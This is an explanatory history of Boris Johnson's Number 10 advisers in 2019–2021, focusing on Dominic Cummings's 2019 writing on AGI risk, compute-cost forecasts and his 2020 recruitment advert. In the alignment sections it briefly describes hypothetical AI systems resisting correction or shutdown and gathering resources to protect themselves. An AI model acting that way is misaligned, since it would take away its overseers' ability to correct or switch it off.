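# Downing Street advisers' interest in AGI and frontier science, 2019–2021

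## Who were the advisers, and what power did they have?

Boris Johnson became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 24 July 2019. Dominic Cummings joined his office at 10 Downing Street (Number 10) that day as his most senior adviser. Cummings had run Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. He wanted to rebuild British government around science, data and technology, and Number 10 took on several technical people over the following year to help. He also held the view, rare near the top of British politics, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, might destroy humanity.

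Over the next two years the government announced a new research agency and published a National AI Strategy. Cummings and his colleagues were special advisers, not ministers, and special advisers in Britain cannot spend public money or sign a policy. Their opinion therefore can't be assumed to have led to these policies.

### What a special adviser may do

British government departments employ permanent civil servants, who must be politically impartial and who keep their jobs when the government changes. Special advisers (often called "spads") are temporary civil servants who do not have to be impartial. Ministers pick them personally, with the prime minister's approval. There is no set process for finding them, according to *Special advisers*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Some advisers handle the press and others know a policy field. All lose their posts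 when their minister leaves office or at a general election, unless they are reappointed. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020* put their number at 116 in December 2020, about fifty of them working for Johnson, in a civil service of more than 450,000.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 bars special advisers from authorising public spending, managing any civil servant except another special adviser, or exercising ministers' legal powers. According to the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*, they can still pass on their minister's instructions, ask officials for papers and data, and hold meetings about the advice that officials are preparing. They can comment on that advice, but they may not suppress it or replace it with their own. An adviser who wanted a department to take up a new subject could therefore ask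 for a paper on it, argue over the draft and ask for another, but officials would still write the advice and a minister would still have to accept it.

Another difficulty for advisers in Number 10 is that the prime minister has no department, while other cabinet ministers have budgets, statutory powers and thousands of officials. Harold Wilson created the Policy Unit in March 1974 to make up some of the difference, as the History of Government blog's *Filling ‘the hole in the centre’* (2024) recounts. Its members read what departments send to the prime minister, give a second opinion on it, follow the progress of policies and bring in ideas from outside government. PoliticsHome (2024) puts the unit's size at fewer than thirty people, who between them have to keep up with every department.

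### The five advisers

Much of the detail about these people comes from statements that three of them wrote for the public inquiry into Covid-19, two or three years after the events. The inquiry's lawyers asked about the pandemic, so science and technology policy comes up mostly in passing.

**Dominic Cummings** worked in Number 10 from 24 July 2019 to 13 November 2020. Journalists usually called him Johnson's chief adviser or chief of staff. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) rejects the second label and gives his official title as "Adviser to the Prime Minister". By his own account, he spent almost all his time outside the pandemic on science, technology and data, civil service reform, national security and Britain's stagnant productivity.

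**Munira Mirza** directed the Policy Unit from 24 July 2019 to 3 February 2022. She is a sociologist who had been one of Johnson's deputies when he was mayor of London, and she helped write the Conservative manifesto for the 2019 election. Her team was about half civil servants and half special advisers, according to *Witness Statement of Munira Mirza* (2023). Her field was social policy, but the unit's science adviser reported to her.

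**Ben Warner**, a physicist turned data scientist, joined Number 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after the election, and left on 18 May 2021. He came from the AI company Faculty via a polling job, and had worked on data for Vote Leave. Warner (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner*, says that he belonged to no political party and became a special adviser mainly because Number 10 could make such appointments quickly. His formal title was "Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data", though he learned this only in early 2021, from the personnel office. He reported to Cummings, outside the Policy Unit. He says that when he started, Number 10 had officials who covered science and technology policy but no specialists in science, analytics, data or technology.

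**James Phillips**, a neuroscientist a few months out of a doctorate, was an adviser from 15 April 2020 to September 2022. Phillips was the Policy Unit's lead on science and technology, and guessed in a Statecraft interview, *How to Build the British ARPA*, that the unit had never had one before. Phillips also advised a secretary of state, the minister in charge of a department.

**Logan Graham** is less well known than the other four but had the brief closest to AI. Graham finished an Oxford doctorate in machine learning in 2020 and was a special adviser to the prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022. In a CV submitted to the US Congress, Graham (2025) claims to have been Johnson's lead adviser on artificial intelligence and to have "conceived of" and written the National AI Strategy. The Cabinet Office's list of advisers for December 2020 confirms that Graham held the post but does not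 describe any adviser's duties, so the only evidence for the claim of authorship is Graham's own account.

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government chief scientific adviser, often worked with this group but was not part of it. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* describes the holder of that post as a leading scientist who gives independent advice to the prime minister and the cabinet and heads the government's science profession. Number 10 therefore already had an official channel for scientific advice. Cummings added people who worked inside the building and answered to him or to Mirza.

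The technical group came together late. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2019* (2019) lists Cummings and Mirza but not Warner, Phillips or Graham. The December 2020 list includes all three, with a footnote recording that Cummings was leaving. All five were in post together for only about four months, from July to mid-November 2020, during the pandemic.

### How much they could get done

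Rachel Wolf, a former Downing Street policy adviser under an earlier prime minister, argues in *A few thoughts on the Downing Street policy unit* (2022) that advisers have less power than they seem to. She says their only real power comes from the prime minister, and they can seldom use it because the prime minister has little time for any one subject. Instead, they spend their days "constantly hinting you might press a nuclear button".

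Phillips gives an example of this. In April 2020 Phillips and some colleagues concluded that the government was using the wrong kind of Covid test. The rules required a very sensitive laboratory test. Phillips argued that speed and scale mattered as much as sensitivity, since a mediocre test given to everybody would find far more cases than an excellent one given to a few. They wrote notes to officials for about three months but could not find anyone able to change the rule. In July Cummings asked for the argument in writing, and Phillips wrote twenty pages in an afternoon. Cummings then called a meeting with Vallance and other senior scientists, who agreed with the paper. Instructions went out only after an official in the prime minister's private office had organised a letter to Johnson and Johnson had heard the case in person.

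Phillips is describing his own success, and the officials might remember it differently, but every step is what one would expect from the rules. The adviser could write and persuade, Cummings could get the right people into a meeting, and only the prime minister could order a change. Phillips complains that even then, the people who had blocked the idea ended up in charge of carrying it out.

Cummings had more influence than an ordinary adviser, though accounts differ on how much. He told the Covid inquiry that no official reported to him and that he could only make "requests" or "suggestions", whose weight depended on how much influence people thought he had with Johnson. He also said that he had more influence in 2019 than in 2020, apart from about two months in the spring. He had reason to play down his power, since he was giving evidence about the government's failures. Mirza, in her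 written evidence to the same inquiry, recalled an understanding that Cummings "had to be broadly happy with any policy developments", which is close to an informal veto. She also wrote that Johnson always signed off on decisions.

Cummings also used the network of advisers in other departments. *Special advisers and the Johnson government* (Durrant, Blacklaws and Zodgekar, 2020), based on interviews with advisers, civil servants and former cabinet ministers, found that many departmental advisers now reported to Number 10 as well as to their own minister, and followed Number 10's instructions. In August 2019 Cummings dismissed Sonia Khan, an adviser to the chancellor, Sajid Javid, without Javid's knowledge. The Independent reported that Khan claimed unfair dismissal and settled before a tribunal heard the case.

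Cummings could block things with a veto, but to start something he needed the cooperation of a minister or an institution. In September 2019 his office invited scientists to Downing Street to discuss a British counterpart to DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. The science minister, Chris Skidmore, chaired the meeting, according to Times Higher Education (2019). Ministers were willing to act on that subject, but Cummings had less success on others. Johnson wanted live data on National Health Service performance in Downing Street, and the service's head, Sir Simon Stevens, reportedly asked what use Johnson would have for such detail. Number 10 got a simplified version, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), a hostile article that draws heavily on unnamed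 sources.

### AGI and AI policy in 2019

Nobody had built an AGI by 2019, and researchers' guesses about when someone would build one ranged from a decade or two to never. The AI systems then in use did narrow jobs, such as recognising faces, translating sentences or playing board games, and a program that beat the world's best Go players could do nothing else.

People who worried about AGI worried mainly about the alignment problem, the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue what people want. A system that does not do so is "non-aligned". Designers have to give the system a goal or train it on examples of good behaviour, and they may get either slightly wrong. With a weak system this hardly matters, because somebody notices the fault and corrects it. A system much more capable than its operators might foresee the correction and prevent it, because it could not reach its goal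 if they changed the goal or switched the system off.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow but excludes a terrible war from which the survivors recovered. Asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases were familiar candidates. Non-aligned AGI was more disputed. Some philosophers and computer scientists thought it the most serious risk of all, while critics replied that AGI was too remote to plan for and that the subject drew attention away from harm existing software was already doing. Few British officials or politicians discussed any of this.

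The officials responsible for AI worked outside Number 10. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital departments, ran central government policy on the subject, and the AI Council, a committee of experts from companies and universities, advised it. They said they wanted to support economic growth by helping British firms build and adopt AI, to train enough people with the necessary skills, and to ensure that data and algorithms were used fairly. A typical example of the work is a guide to using AI in the public sector, which the Office for AI published with the Government Digital Service and which Warner had helped write while at Faculty. The digital department also led on the use of data, Warner says, and a team in the business department led on science policy. An adviser in Number 10 who wanted the government to take AGI seriously would have had to persuade officials who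 answered to two secretaries of state, or persuade Johnson to tell them to do so.

### Timeline

When the National AI Strategy came out, Cummings had been gone for ten months and Warner for four. Mirza, Phillips and Graham were still in their posts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2019 | Johnson becomes prime minister; Cummings and Mirza enter Number 10 |
| 12 December 2019 | The Conservatives win the general election; Warner starts the next day |
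| 2 January 2020 | Cummings advertises on his blog for unusual recruits to Number 10 |
| 23 March 2020 | The UK goes into its first Covid-19 lockdown |
| 15 April 2020 | Phillips starts |
| July 2020 | Graham starts |
| 13 November 2020 | Cummings leaves Number 10 |
| 19 February 2021 | The government announces the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) |
| 18 May 2021 | Warner leaves |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the National AI Strategy |

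## What did Cummings argue about AGI before he entered Downing Street?

On 1 March 2019, less than five months before he entered Number 10, Cummings published *On the referendum #31* on his personal blog. It is a long post about military procurement, nuclear weapons, China and AI, and roughly the last third is about AGI. Cummings sometimes edited old posts, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism mentions that he was criticised for adding the words "Sars coronavirus" to another post from the same month. But the AGI passages are very probably original, because readers argued with them in the first few comments.

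### How a post about procurement got to AGI

Most of the post is about why governments are slow to use new technology. The main example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to sort through drone video with AI. Analysts had been watching the footage and typing counts of people and cars into spreadsheets, and nobody looked at most of it. A team of six, none of them AI experts, brought in outside specialists, had people label more than 150,000 images, and tested early versions with the analysts who would use them. Just over six months later, the software was working on real missions against ISIS. Cummings's account comes from an admiring article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He concluded that the technology had been the easy part, and that the Pentagon had struggled more with its own bureaucracy than with the enemy.

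Cummings thought that a few Americans had solved this problem decades earlier with what he called "systems management", and that governments had then forgotten it. He had described it in a 2017 paper, *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*. Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of the first American intercontinental missiles, cut the approvals he needed to one document a year and held monthly "Black Saturdays" at which managers had to report bad news. George Mueller, who ran the Apollo programme, replaced monthly updates with daily ones and displayed all the data in a central control room. In March 2019 Cummings listed uses for this knowledge, including the Brexit negotiations, a better team in Downing Street, avoiding nuclear war, and the question "how would you build a Manhattan Project for safe AGI?"

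Cummings used the handling of nuclear weapons as evidence that governments manage dangerous technology badly. In *On the referendum #31* he mentions nuclear weapons that crews loaded onto a plane by accident and then left unattended, a 2013 Pentagon advisory report that found military systems open to cyberattack, and false alarms, including one set off by a bear. The United States and Russia still kept missiles ready to launch on warning. He argued that adding AI to these systems would make crises faster and more confusing. If leaders paid so little attention to nuclear safety, he saw no reason to think they were managing anything else well.

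Although Cummings urged far more caution about where AI was heading, he also made a case in the post for building up a British AI industry. He complained that the government had let Google buy DeepMind, the London AI company, "for trivial money". He thought London had a potential strategic advantage because AI companies, finance and government were all in one city, and he mocked Brussels for publishing documents about "AI and trust". He also took seriously the investor Ian Hogarth's argument that a country with a big enough lead in AI might become impossible to catch. He did not say in the post what Britain should do if building up the industry conflicted with being cautious.

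### How soon, and at what price

Cummings did not claim to know when AGI would arrive. His main source for an early date was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and 90% by 2050. According to TIME, Legg gave the 2028 estimate in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Cummings also quoted Legg as saying "I think human extinction will probably occur", but the quotation is misleading without its context. Legg had begun that sentence with "Eventually", and then pointed out that extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. He guessed that the chance of extinction within a year was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

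Cummings contrasted Legg's view with that of two unnamed physicists, whom he described as among the smartest people he had ever spoken to. They knew the leading AI researchers and thought AGI would probably take dozens of Nobel-level ideas. They considered 50 to 80 years a better bet than 20. They expected the excitement about neural networks to fade, as excitement about quantum computing had twenty years before.

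Cummings said he could not judge between the experts, but argued that even the best of them see only a short way ahead. He borrowed two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later. Both men were too pessimistic, while the physicists' quantum computing example is about people who were too optimistic, so together the examples support wide uncertainty more than they support early AGI. Cummings himself concluded only that people should put more resources into reducing the risks.

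Cummings was more specific about money. In 2018 OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Cummings quoted the answer given in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) to how long anyone could afford this growth.

At that rate, computing use grows tenfold in just under a year. Computing was also getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every four to twelve years, so Carey calculated that costs grew a little more slowly, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Because of an error in the footnotes, these figures are too long. They should be about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes the final answer by six months at most.) The largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost roughly $10 million. The spending ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, because the United States had once spent about that share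 on the Manhattan Project.

Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or about 4.3 tenfold steps. At 1.1 to 1.4 years a step, that would take 4.7 to 6 years. Counting from July 2018, the trend would reach a $200 billion experiment between spring 2023 and summer 2024, and then it would have to stop.

The worry was that AI experiments might soon use as much computing as a human brain does during childhood. Carey took a mid-range estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain, 10¹⁸ operations per second, and calculated that eighteen years of it would take about 3,500 times the computing AlphaGo Zero had used. If OpenAI's trend continued, an experiment would reach that size within three and a half years. This matters only if programmers can find a way of learning as efficient as the brain's. Estimates of the brain's computing differ by a factor of more than a hundred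 billion, and Cummings warned that the mid-range one might be a thousand times too low.

Cummings disputed the spending ceiling of 1% of GDP. He had read the memoir of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, and said that science and engineering, not money, had held the project back. If Groves had needed more than 1% of GDP, Cummings wrote, he would have got it. Cummings argued that America's defence budget at the height of the Cold War was a better guide to what it might spend in a struggle for survival, and that this would put the limit "at least 5-8 times" higher.

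He may well have been right about the politics, but his correction makes little difference to the date. When costs grow tenfold every year or so, they reach a limit eight times higher within about a year of reaching the original one.

| Most that anybody would spend on one experiment | Tenfold steps from $10 million | Years from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (yearly research budget of a very large technology company) | 3.3 | 3.6–4.6 |
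| $200 billion (1% of US GDP) | 4.3 | 4.7–6.0 |
| $1 trillion (5%) | 5.0 | 5.5–7.0 |
| $1.6 trillion (8%) | 5.2 | 5.7–7.3 |
| $3 trillion (15%, the share the US spent on defence in 1952) | 5.5 | 6.0–7.7 |

Cummings's multiple adds between nine and fifteen months. The original ceiling was also fairly generous, because it compared three years of Manhattan Project spending with one year's GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP, and NASA's spending at the height of Apollo at about 0.8%.

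The projection therefore depended on the growth rate, which fell sharply almost at once. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts around ten doublings in the computing power used by the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. At Carey's rates, the largest experiment of mid-2020 should have cost between $270 million and $660 million, but GPT-3, OpenAI's language model released around then, may have cost $5 million to $12 million.

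Spending later rose very fast, but by 2025 it was still far below the forecast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, cost $7 billion. One training run costs less, since the owner can reuse the machine. If the trend continues, the leading machine will cost $200 billion in June 2030, six or seven years after a single experiment was forecast to cost that much.

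The forecast was not Cummings's own, and Carey had warned that the trend might stop sooner. The forecast's failure is weak evidence about when AGI will come. By Cummings's own account, money did not determine how long the Manhattan Project took. If AGI depends on new ideas, nobody can predict its date from a budget. His argument was stronger when he asked what people might do if they came to believe that $100 billion of hardware would let them take over the world, because they might try even if they were wrong.

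One commenter made the related objection that scientists on the Manhattan and Apollo projects already knew the underlying principles, so more people and better organisation could speed up the work, but that this was not true of AGI. The commenter also called deep learning a dead end because it needed ever more data. That claim now looks wrong, since every leading AI system of the 2020s uses deep learning. The point about principles was a serious challenge to Cummings, who saw AGI partly as a management problem. He replied at some length, but only to defend the mathematician John von Neumann, whom the commenter had called a monster for wanting a first strike on the Soviet Union.

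### Build it in secret or in the open?

Cummings relied on other people's arguments for why AGI would be dangerous. He took one from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, who argued that almost any goal gives a rational system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and copy itself, and that it would do so unless its designers took steps to prevent it. He took another from Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, who told people expecting humans and robots to work in teams that a robot cannot be your teammate if it does not agree with your objectives.

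Yudkowsky gave the example of an off switch. The system must let people press it, must not press it before they do, and must keep both behaviours when it rewrites its own code. He said that with something smarter than its makers, "you have to get it right on the first try."

In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings described a dilemma about how anyone should develop AGI. One government or company could do it in secret, but Cummings bet that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind and similar companies, and thought it safest to assume that dangerous breakthroughs would leak almost instantly. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from catching mistakes. He quoted an engineer who said that secret computer systems had proved less secure than ones that outsiders could examine and attack. He also cited the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who complained that small secretive teams conduct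 a "blind search", unable to predict the results of their work and cut off from people who could warn them.

Openness therefore looks better, but engineers secured the internet's open systems by letting them fail and then repairing them. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will get the chance to repair a failed AGI. Cummings asked, "Are we snookered?!" He added that the alignment problem might have no solution, or might be so hard that only an AGI could solve it.

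Cummings overstated the dilemma. Earlier in the post, he says that the KGB stole much of America's precision-weapons technology and the Soviet Union still could not compete, which suggests that a leak need not be a disaster. A stolen AI system might be different, because a thief can copy software and run it. GPT-2 was a better example. OpenAI had announced the language model that February but withheld the full version for safety reasons, and Cummings estimated that a resourceful person could recreate it for about $100,000. Nobody could recreate the product of a $200 billion experiment that cheaply, though a spy might still steal the finished system.

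Cummings also did not distinguish between letting outsiders inspect a design and letting everybody build it. Church and Esvelt wanted scientists to work in the open so that other people could warn them before something went wrong, which does not require trial and error. One organisation could build an AGI and have outside experts check the plans before anybody switched it on. Theft would get easier because more people would know the secrets, but this would be a middle way between the two options. Cummings seems to have accepted a similar compromise for GPT-2, since he agreed with a writer who compared OpenAI to a researcher who finds a security flaw and does not publish it straight away.

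The claim about the first try depends on whether what developers learn from systems too weak to resist correction still applies to one strong enough to resist. To try to avoid this problem, Omohundro proposed starting with limited systems that designers could prove safe, then working up to powerful ones with high confidence in their safety at each stage. Cummings strongly recommended the paper that sets this out, but he put it in the reading list at the end and never mentioned it in connection with the dilemma.

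The dilemma holds if an AGI is easy to steal and use, and if nothing learned from weaker systems applies to it. Both conditions were possible in 2019, but Cummings only sketched arguments for them.

None of the commenters took up this argument. One thought the first self-aware AI would probably be "sociopathic", because it is easier to build a system that looks after itself than an altruistic one, and blamed the practice, used by DeepMind, of training AI on competitive games. Another told Cummings to be less optimistic about progress, since chipmakers had reached the point where wires were only a few atoms wide. Cummings had partly dealt with this in the post, where he conceded that transistors were close to their physical limits but pointed out that specialised chips were keeping up the improvement.

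### The remedy

Cummings did not think normal politics could cope with AGI. He wrote that many politicians still did not understand television after seventy years of it. He thought technical people were also naive, because they assumed that a group of really smart people with real power must be working on the most dangerous problems somewhere at the top. He also sympathised with researchers who feared that politicians would go straight from ignoring AGI to panicking about it.

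Cummings's hypothesis was that dealing with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI and climate change would take a "weird alliance" of technical people, political "renegades" and the public, who would surround the political insiders. Powerful people would have to learn different ways of getting things done. He expected this to happen only if some "freak individual/group" appeared, probably in a crisis, or if somebody found a way to change politicians' incentives. He thought the world also needed a new global institution that people everywhere could trust, and dismissed the United Nations as "worse than useless" for this purpose. Public opinion would have to overcome the insiders' resistance. He said he had an idea for a project that might achieve all this and promised to write about it separately.

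This is a very thin plan for reducing the risk from AGI. Cummings gives the new institution no powers, members or budget. He does not suggest that Britain fund alignment research, help DeepMind with its security or require anything of AI companies, though a British government could have done any of these. His proposal is closer to a theory of how outsiders can get control of a political system. It looks a good deal like Vote Leave, which had also bypassed most politicians and appealed directly to the public.

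In the reading list, Cummings recommended an essay by Hogarth, who he said had deep connections to the field, "whereas I am extremely non-expert but interested". He wrote that a tiny number of people took AI safety extremely seriously, and that they had almost no overlap with government.

### LessWrong, and his other interests

Many of those people read LessWrong, and Cummings clearly read some of its writers. The same list includes a paper by Yudkowsky on how fast an AI might improve itself and an essay on why institutions fail by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular on the forum.

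The forum's readers were divided about him. When they discussed *The unrecognised simplicities of effective action #2*, one accused him of surrounding himself with "the trappings of expertise he obviously doesn't have" and compared the paper to an email from a Nigerian prince. Another liked the description of NASA but did not believe Brexit had anything to do with it. By January 2020, the person who started a thread called *Dominic Cummings* described him as "essentially a rationalist", a term many LessWrong readers use for themselves. A commenter there believed he had been a regular on the site for years but did not know his username. That is poor evidence that he belonged to the community, though the borrowed quotations and the reading list are much better evidence that it influenced him.

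He also knew scientists outside that circle, including Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. The two got to know each other through their blogs and a meeting at Google, according to the notes for a podcast on which Hsu later interviewed him.

AGI was a small part of Cummings's writing. He had been interested in future technology for years. *Choice Writings of Dominic Cummings*, a reader's guide to his work, advises skipping most of one essay on government and education unless the reader wants "a deep-dive into tech predictions from 2013". Shortly before March 2019 he had blogged about Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who argues that AI systems need a model of cause and effect, and had linked to some AI papers. But he wrote far more often about management and government. *The World According to Dominic Cummings*, another reader's summary, describes his wish to shrink departments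 and let parts of government run like start-ups. In 2018 he had written a long essay about ARPA.

He was also interested in forecasting and wanted Whitehall to reward officials whose predictions came true. But he was wary of betting markets. Some hedge funds had accurate private polls before the 2016 referendum, and he pointed out that they could have placed misleading bets to fool other investors, though he had no evidence that any did.

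Two of his later posts link to *On the referendum #31*. One is about accidents at high-security biological laboratories. The other, published in June 2019, the month before he joined Number 10, is about "seeing rooms", which surround a team with live data and models so that everyone can look at a problem together. Its title also mentions high-performance government and "cognitive technologies", but not AGI.

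## Whom did Number 10 recruit, and was anyone hired to work on AI risk?

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after the election, Cummings published *'Two hands are a lot'* on his blog. It was an advert of nearly 3,000 words for jobs in Downing Street, and most of the press coverage was about his request for "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". The advert is good evidence of which of his many interests he wanted to hire people for, and AI risk was not among them.

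Cummings told the Covid inquiry that his plan for 2020 had been to recruit excellent people, persuade Johnson to begin radical changes to Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, and then leave by Christmas or move to a very different role. But applicants had to commit to at least two years.

### The advert

Cummings opened with a quotation from Yudkowsky, whom he introduced as "AI Expert, Less Wrong etc", but the quotation is about government. It describes a "bad Nash equilibrium" in which many governments are stuck. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, so a bad one can last even if everybody involved would prefer something else.

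In the rest of the post, Cummings never mentions AGI, the alignment problem or existential risk. He thought there were "trillion dollar bills lying on the street" where five subjects meet: training people for high performance, the science of prediction, communication, the institutions at the top of government, and "data science, AI and cognitive technologies". He discussed AI as a way to help ministers make decisions. His examples were seeing rooms, software for arguing from evidence, and forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. He wanted to run tournaments on sets of related questions about subjects such as Brexit.

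He listed seven categories of recruit.

| Category | Whom Cummings wanted |
|---|---|
| Data scientists and software developers | Outstanding mathematicians and physicists who could program, and developers to build tools with them |
| Economists | Recent graduates with very strong maths who knew the standard theories and the arguments against them |
| Policy experts | People who could argue about their subject with the best in the world |
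| Project managers | People with one-in-10,000 skill and temperament |
| Communication experts | Specialists in television and digital media, or people from film and advertising |
| Junior researchers | Very clever new graduates, one of whom would be his assistant and give up many weekends |
| Weirdos and misfits | Artists, "wild cards" and people who had never been to university |

Cummings gave applicants for the data scientist jobs a reading list. One paper was about warning signs that a physical system is about to tip into a different state, and Cummings thought the approach might also work for finance or epidemics. The first lockdown began less than three months later. Another paper compared statistical and machine-learning methods in a forecasting contest that a hybrid of the two had won. There was also a paper on using machine learning to predict chaotic systems, a review of research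 on what goes viral, and a paper on whether networks dominated by a few hubs are as common as people had thought. The last paper found that the frequency and severity of wars between states fitted a model in which neither changes over time, despite all the other changes in the world. Cummings asked applicants whether that claim "stacks up".

Two papers for the economists, both published in Science in 2015, came closer to AGI. One was about computational rationality, the study of how a mind or machine should decide when thinking itself takes time and effort. The other was about economic reasoning and AI. Researchers who worry about AGI use many of the same ideas. Omohundro's argument about self-protecting machines, for example, is about rational systems. Cummings did not point out this connection to applicants. He gave them the papers as an example of what they might discuss at work.

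In two other places in the advert, Cummings reused ideas from his March 2019 post but left out AGI. In the post he had wondered how to build a Manhattan Project for safe AGI. In the advert he cited the Manhattan Project as a model of project management, and the job he suggested for a brilliant construction firm was widening the A1 road north of Newcastle. He had also complained in the post that the people who took AI safety seriously had almost no overlap with government. He made the same complaint in the advert about climate change, asking how many of the twenty people who best understood the science worked for the government or would within five years.

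An AI safety researcher could have applied as a policy expert or a misfit, and Cummings may have deliberately left his more unusual worries out of a public advert. But anyone who knew him only from this post would have thought he saw AI as one of his tools.

### How people reacted

Applicants had to send a CV and a one-page letter to a Gmail address. Security experts said using Gmail for government business put the country at risk, according to The New European. Employment lawyers disliked the reference to the assistant being about 21, which might count as age discrimination. They also disliked the warning that Cummings would "bin" people within weeks if they did not fit.

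Number 10 soon said the post had only asked for "expressions of interest" and that Cummings had no authority to appoint civil servants. It would not say how many people it wanted or whether anyone had approved the jobs, according to Civil Service World's *'Misfits and weirdos' must apply via normal civil service HR channels*. The official answer in UK Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office* was that the post "does not set out proposed recruitment processes".

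The rules on fair and open competition restricted Cummings less than they seemed to, because they cover permanent officials. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees the rules, has no role in appointing special advisers ("spads"), and Cummings had written that he wanted to hire "some as spads and perhaps some as officials".

Dave Penman, who led the FDA, the senior civil servants' union, called it a "laudable aim" to bring in people who think differently, but objected to how Cummings would choose them. Cummings had written that Whitehall people who talked about diversity were usually "babbling" about gender identity, but that he wanted "true cognitive diversity". Penman replied that Cummings misunderstood the modern civil service and its "rich diversity", and that it would be ironic if he ended up surrounded by people who agreed with him. Personnel Today reports that Penman also said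 on BBC radio that people whose jobs depend on one man's favour are badly placed to tell him he is wrong.

Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, agreed that government needed more scientists and economists but said it would have to pay them better. He chaired an economics consultancy full of people who met Cummings's criteria and earned a lot more than government economists. Sir David Normington, another former senior official, warned that Cummings could not change Whitehall without allies, and that insulting arts graduates from Oxford and Cambridge distracted from his interesting ideas. Both comments are in Global Government Forum's *Cummings blog challenged by top Whitehall figures* (2020).

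Other critics thought Cummings expected too much of data. A writer in the New Statesman pointed out that people had been working on forecasting for decades, with some success, and that no great leap was imminent. The writer wondered who in Number 10 would read a memo on theoretical computer science, and what the Python programs would be for. TheArticle's *Dominic Cummings' job ad* makes the more basic objection that physics and statistics cannot supply a government's moral principles. This is a good argument about subjects like welfare, where the hard part is deciding who should lose out, but it was a worse guide to the spring of 2020, when ministers urgently needed to understand exponential growth. Cummings told the inquiry that the mathematician Tim Gowers was among those who explained exponential growth to him.

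Many people who knew Whitehall agreed with much of Cummings's criticism of the civil service but doubted his remedy. Haddon, in *Reforming the civil service needs more than a smart Dominic Cummings blogpost*, argued that building a new team in Number 10 was far easier than lasting reform. Sam Freedman, who had worked with Cummings at the Department for Education, made a similar case when Cummings left Number 10, in an article included in *Dominic Cummings* (a collection of press comment, not the LessWrong thread of the same title). Freedman noted that a 1968 report had already criticised the civil service for its lack of specialists. He thought little had changed because the system suits ministers, who last about two years in a job and gain little from slow, expert policymaking. He added that none of the policies he and Cummings had worked on at the department had been properly trialled.

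The warmest welcome came from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often care about AI risk. They connected the jobs to AI risk because of the Yudkowsky quotation and Cummings's older writing. One recommended the jobs to British readers with a gift for maths or project management, because Cummings seemed likely to be receptive to ideas about AI safety. Another pointed to his March 2019 post and hoped somebody from the movement would join the team and keep reminding him of the subject. A third considered emailing ideas to the Gmail address, including ways to reduce the risk from AI arms races, but someone else advised against cold emails. On LessWrong, one reader was impressed that somebody who talked like them had real power, but was confused that his main achievement seemed to be Brexit.

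### Who came

Number 10 does not seem to have published how many people applied or were hired. Cummings had warned that he might not be able to reply to everyone, because he was swamped with responses when he last advertised publicly, in 2015. The recruits whose names are known came by several routes, and the advert was often not the main one.

**Ben Warner** started at Number 10 nearly three weeks before the advert appeared. Cummings, who knew him from Vote Leave, had suggested that he join because Number 10 needed more expertise in data and analysis. Warner had done a doctorate at University College London on the magnetism of single molecules, then led a data science team at Faculty, which his brother Marc had co-founded and ran. In February 2020 officials tried to turn him from a special adviser into an "expert adviser", but gave up after he objected because nobody could tell him what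 the new job would pay.

**James Phillips** got his job through the advert, but he already knew Cummings a little. Both belonged to a loose network of people interested in why the early ARPA and Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, were so productive. During his doctorate Phillips had become interested in how to organise and fund scientists better, and he expected to work on this in government.

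Andrew Sabisky resigned in February 2020 after complaints about views he had previously expressed on race, intelligence and eugenics, according to LittleSis, an online database of powerful people. The opposition MP Ed Davey asked how many others the government had hired on the same terms. In a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Chloe Smith said that Sabisky had been a contractor from 10 to 17 February, not a special adviser. She did not say how many others there were or describe his work. LittleSis names two other people who reportedly got short contracts through the recruitment drive, Baroness Wolf of Dulwich and Professor Vernon Gibson.

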